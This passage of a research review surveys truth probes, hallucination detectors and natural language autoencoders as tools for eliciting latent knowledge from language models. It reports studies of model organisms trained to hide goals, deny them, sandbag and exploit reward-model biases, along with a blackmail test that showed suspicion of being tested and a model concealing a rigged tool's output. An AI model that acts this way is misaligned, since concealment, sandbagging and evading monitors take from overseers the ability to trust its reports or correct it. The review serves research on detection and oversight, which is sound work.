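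They tested it on denials with the reasoning removed, using eight models, one of them new. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models (including the citation fabricator), 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the mathematics model. The median was about 0.91, compared with 0.75 for both of the earlier probes, which suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the detectors rather than from a missing signal.

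However, the models' own output probabilities worked just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which also gave a median AUROC of about 0.91. As in the experiments of Villuri and colleagues, much of the knowledge that a probe appeared to uncover was available without one. A harder test would use a model trained so that these probabilities don't reveal whether its response was truthful.

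The mathematics model shows how interpreting a result can become circular. The earlier study found its strongest evidence of belief in this model. When the probe failed on it, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. They have some evidence for this, because the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. But either a failed detector or a wrong label could produce the low score, and researchers who trust their detector will be inclined to blame the label.

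Their other tests run into the problems that Smith and colleagues describe. In one, a model consistently gives the same answer to an exam question, then switches when it sees a hint that points to a different answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues count the new answer as a falsehood that the model doesn't believe, although the hint may have changed what it believes. In another, Chinese models repeat official positions on politically sensitive topics. An American model labels each answer by judging whether it contains a falsehood, so a model that believed the official version would count as lying. Those labels are close to ordinary correctness labels. The probes scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, but this doesn't establish that they detected what the models believed.

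The eighth model organism promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but it does so only when talking to enterprise customers. It denies having this goal no matter who asks. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to customers on the free plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only on the free plan would probably not discover the goal.

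### Speaking as a scholar of 1500

When a model adopts a persona, a truth probe might read the persona's beliefs instead of what the model otherwise treats as true. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this by asking Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to speak as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% otherwise. The probes' readings also moved towards "true" on these falsehoods.

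Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the models' activations. This should have undone most of the persona's effect if the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true and the model's answer depended on that representation. It reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but they accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

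So a probe can predict a model's answers very well without reading what produces them. These directions tracked the answers but largely failed Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, at least for this persona. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, and the model might also represent truth in other directions that the intervention left in place.

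In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that role-play changes probe readings much less than it changes what models say. They had models play ten historical figures and five generic characters. For each character, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that light waves travel through an ether.

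The readings are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B to speak as a character raised the reading for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that people also accepted at the time scored 0.86. When someone challenged the false beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended them only 14% of the time.

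The two studies partly agree, since both found readings that lean towards the character's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that falsehoods a character would believe scored higher than ones it would reject, for all 15 characters when the character was set by a prompt. The size of the effect is hard to compare because the studies used different characters and measures.

Some kinds of training had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. After this fine-tuning in Llama, false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the perpetrators moved by 0.28 towards "true". The model defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged. Similarly, training a model to fabricate citations might or might not change its beliefs, and the fake citations alone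 wouldn't show whether it had.

Probes built on a model's default assistant persona may also be less accurate when the model adopts another persona, according to the abstract of *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*. The paper found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas.

### Hallucination probes and lying models

None of the detectors in these studies learned from hallucination labels. The Apollo probe comes closest, because its training sentences are from Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false facts, but its labels record whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. In Jayabahu's game, the models lied, but the probes learned from a fact stated in the prompt. No published study appears to have taken a probe trained on hallucination labels and tested it on a model whose answer contradicts its verified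 belief.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because Obeso and colleagues' probes already flag made-up citations in long answers and Cooney and colleagues have released their citation fabricator. But a high probe score on the fabricator's citations would be hard to interpret. Many made-up titles would do equally well, so a model's next-word probabilities may be spread out whether it makes up a title on purpose or by mistake. A probe that detects uncertainty could therefore flag both kinds of citation.

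The model's denials would be a better test, because the claim that it never makes up sources doesn't involve an obscure title that the model might be unsure about. If a hallucination probe flagged this claim, but not the same claim from a model that doesn't make up sources, that would be evidence that the probe detects something closer to belief than to doubt. To be worth using, the probe would also have to beat the simpler method of asking the model whether it told the truth and comparing its probabilities of "yes" and "no".

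## Did hallucination research draw effort away from the harder problem?

Researchers have trained many hallucination probes, but apparently nobody has tested one where a model knows more than its overseer or contradicts its own verified belief. It is tempting to conclude that the field abandoned ELK for something easier. That charge combines three claims:

1. The researchers who study hallucinations used to work on the knowledge gap.
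2. They gave it up for benchmarks with correctness labels.
3. Without hallucination research, more people would have worked on the knowledge gap.

Publication records can help test the first two claims. The third is about what people would otherwise have done, so any verdict on it is partly guesswork. Nobody seems to have argued for all three in print.

### From prizes to theory

Soon after publishing its report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that might solve ELK. It judged 30 proposals in a first round in January 2022 and paid $70,000 to eight people. According to its *ELK prize results*, published that March, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

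A proposal could win if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, and ARC usually had a new one ready. For example, Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. If a series of robbers each steal the diamond and put up a screen showing a film of it, each a little faster than the last, eventually one puts up the screen between two camera frames. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "gone" to "safe", although the robbery has barely changed, so training could penalise such jumps. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but changes the facts a lot, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

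The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. By November 2022 it had turned to more basic theory. It published a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC called this open problem central to its approach to ELK. It hoped to explain why a model normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and then to flag cases where the model predicts one for a different reason.

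Hallucination research can't have prompted this turn. ARC's paper came out a month before Burns and colleagues presented their label-free probe, and Azaria and Mitchell didn't apply probes to hallucinations until 2023. ARC also hadn't given up on ELK, since the theory was meant to solve it. In spring 2025, David Matolcsi criticised the programme in three posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He focused on difficulties with the theory itself, in finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities.

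Interest in ELK did fall, at least on LessWrong, where much of the early discussion took place. The forum's list of posts on the subject, which opens with a passage from Christiano and colleagues, had 109 entries by April 2026. Of these, 56 are from 2022, 20 from 2023, 11 from 2024 and 14 from 2025. But the steepest drop came when the contest ended. There were 24 posts in the first three months of 2022 and only 32 in the other nine. None of the 109 titles mentions hallucination. At least seven of the posts from 2023 are about the label-free probe or the problems with it, so part of the discussion moved from proposals to experiments. (The list is a crude measure, because it leaves out most academic papers.)

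Assuming that matching names belong to the same people, a few prize winners went on to study truth probes. Marks co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*. Vikrant Varma co-wrote a paper directly about ELK, which showed that label-free probes can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth. Oam Patel is the best example for the claim that hallucination research drew effort away, having co-written *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used TruthfulQA and aimed partly to reduce hallucinations. But even there, Patel and the other co-authors presented their work as following the research on latent knowledge. Many hallucination researchers had not been working on the harder problem in the first place. Azaria and Mitchell, for instance, started from the problem of false statements.

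### What the citations show

Papers on hallucination detection and papers on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) cite each other, but for different purposes. Bao and colleagues cite ELK as a possible use for their probes and say that the hard part is questions whose answers people can't verify.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, an alignment paper, uses probes as evidence that models have knowledge to elicit. Its method adds a description of the evaluator, such as "easily swayed by the user", to each training example. After training, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model already has some idea of what such an evaluator would want. The paper argues that models have latent knowledge of this kind, citing the probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, along with evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers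 are right.

The probe results are weaker than a list of citations suggests. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences, and the label-free probe can pick up whatever feature is most prominent. The method itself doesn't use probes, so it could work even if this evidence were worthless. It was tested on one-digit sums, which anyone can check, with a training reward that favoured agreeing with the user. It cut the rate at which the model accepted wrong answers from about 48% to 22%, although three of the nine runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

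Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, give more support to the charge. They credit Mallen and colleagues (2023) with introducing both the ELK problem and contrast-consistent search. In fact ARC posed the problem in 2021 and Burns and colleagues proposed the method in 2022. A wrong date would hardly matter, but the problem has changed as well. Under their definition, a model has latent knowledge of a correct answer $y^*$ if it gives some other answer, and yet there is a layer and a linear function $\phi$ of its activations for which

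$$\phi(h_{y^*}) > \phi(h_y) \quad \text{for every other answer } y$$

where $h_y$ is the activation after the model reads the question followed by answer $y$. The definition doesn't mention an overseer. It is also far too easy to satisfy. With four possible answers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, there is nearly always some $\phi$ that puts any answer you like on top, including a false one. Taken literally, the model would have latent knowledge of almost every fact it gets wrong.

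Park and colleagues add a check that the chosen features affect the model's output, but the procedure as published needs the correct answer at every step. It looks for features that differ between the correct answer and the others, keeps those that make the correct answer more likely, and pushes the activations along them. The model then gives the correct answer about 80% to 87% of the time, which isn't very surprising. An overseer who doesn't know the correct answer couldn't run the procedure.

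This is a very clear case of an easier task presented under the harder one's name. But it is one paper, and a careless one (the six results in its main table average 83.4%, not the 84.7% in its abstract). It shows that a paper can use ELK's vocabulary without working on ELK's problem, but not how often that happens, or that Park and colleagues would otherwise have worked on the knowledge gap. To find out how common it is, someone would have to sample papers that cite ELK and count how many test a method on questions the overseer gets wrong.

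### Reading activations without correctness labels

Meanwhile, work on ELK continued. Finke and colleagues trained models to withhold what they know from a weaker overseer, and Canavan and colleagues tested methods for eliciting knowledge without reliable labels. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. It got all 129 of their two-choice questions right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. Suppressing one internal feature associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model still had most of the knowledge and could use it.

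The most ambitious of the new tools came from the same company in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate activations into ordinary text. It has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing $\hat{h}(z)$. Training minimises the average error:

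$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Nobody has to label anything as true or false. A description that leaves out something important about the activation should lead to a worse reconstruction, and reinforcement learning makes such descriptions less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

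The verbalizer reached about half of that score before the reinforcement learning began. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these descriptions raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers admit that this step introduces unknown biases. It is awkward for ELK because the verbalizer is first trained on another model's guesses about what an activation contains.

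The design closely resembles one that won prizes in ARC's contest. Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers were useful to a second AI, which in the most common version had to guess the predictor's activations. The new design may not have come directly from those entries, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit a similar 2023 proposal by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt. But Marks, who is listed among the prize winners, is also the last author of the new paper.

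ARC's counterexamples also apply here. In one, a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, so that the second AI learns a lot from answers that are uninformative to a human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

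ARC's harder counterexample was a reporter that carries information in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. The results are less reassuring for this case. Deleting false claims related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, a related false claim might name a king the passage never mentions. One explanation is that wrong but related details help the reconstructor, in which case training would do little to remove them. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

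#### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the method to audit new models before releasing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test, but the description of one activation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

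Nobody knows for certain what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. Steering the model's activations towards "this is a test" made signs of suspicion more common in the descriptions, and steering the other way made them less common. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic never increased these signs and often reduced them. This approach is similar in spirit to Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The percentages mean little, because the researchers counted a conversation if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed suspicion. On the blackmail test, the method even found suspicion less often than it appeared in the model's own written reasoning.

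In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 but didn't tell the user, who had asked for the tool's help, that the tool had returned a different number. A grader comparing the answer with a reference would mark it correct and miss this omission. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. At the answer itself, they also referred to deception. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported the suggestion that it had relied on its earlier calculation.

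The closest thing to a test of ELK was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it worked out that the model was exploiting flaws that the model knew about. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge.

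Most attempts failed, and this one's success depended on the choice of layer. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. The text also may not have come entirely from the activation. The verbalizer was a copy of the audited model, so it had been trained on the invented study too, and may have supplied some details from that training. An auditor can learn the secret from either source, but the difference is important to anyone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular moment.

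#### How far to trust them

A tool for reading what a model knows can itself hallucinate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could easily catch some of its mistakes by checking its descriptions against the text that the model was processing. They found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could establish these patterns only for claims about the text. Nobody can directly look up what the model was thinking, so the patterns may not hold for claims about its thinking, which matter most to ELK. The researchers use the descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

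The tool also takes a lot of compute. A linear probe needs one weighted sum per activation, whereas this tool writes about 500 tokens, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. Its clear advantage over a probe is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. It's hard to see which labels for a probe would have led them to those examples.

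### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and others, had described a similar move at Google DeepMind.

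If anything is drawing effort away from the hardest version of ELK, this change seems a more likely cause than hallucination research. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, and a full account of a model's mechanisms might have helped provide one. Anthropic's reasons for the change are unrelated to factual errors. Lindsey points to AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to the growing need to find out what they were "thinking". Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so overseers who read only the text will miss more.

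These are practical versions of the problem ARC described. Lindsey argues that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team is also developing alternatives to natural language autoencoders for reading activations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a much simpler method, which uses a single linear map per layer to show the concepts a model is working with.

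### More researchers or an easier problem

The claim that more people would otherwise have worked on the knowledge gap is the hardest to judge. Most hallucination research serves people who want accurate chatbots, and it seems unlikely that many of the researchers would have worked on the knowledge gap instead. If effort was diverted, it was most likely in projects that alignment funders supported, such as the probes for long answers by Obeso and colleagues. That money could have paid for a test with a weak overseer. But the only grant whose size is public was $6,000, and the funder chose hallucinations as practice for detecting deception.

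In the clearest example of researchers changing subject, they moved away from hallucination research. Most of the Goodfire team that used probes to reduce hallucinations went on to build probes for cheating. This supports the more generous reading, that a shared method and vocabulary gave researchers a commercial reason to learn skills that alignment needs. But this is only one company, and its researchers may have been interested in safety all along.

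Hallucination research could draw effort away from the harder problem even if no researcher left it. If "latent knowledge" comes to mean any right answer that a probe can find and the model didn't give, then a good score on TruthfulQA looks like progress on ELK, and a funder or a laboratory might reasonably conclude that the problem is being solved. *MechELK* shows how this could happen. So far there is little sign that the people whose decisions matter most have made this mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't treat accuracy on factual questions as proof that their tool worked, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes ARC's problem correctly, although it relies too heavily on the early probes.

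So "abandoned" seems to be the wrong word, but the risk of confusion is real and would be easy to reduce. A paper that claims to elicit latent knowledge could state who the overseer is and which test questions the overseer gets wrong.
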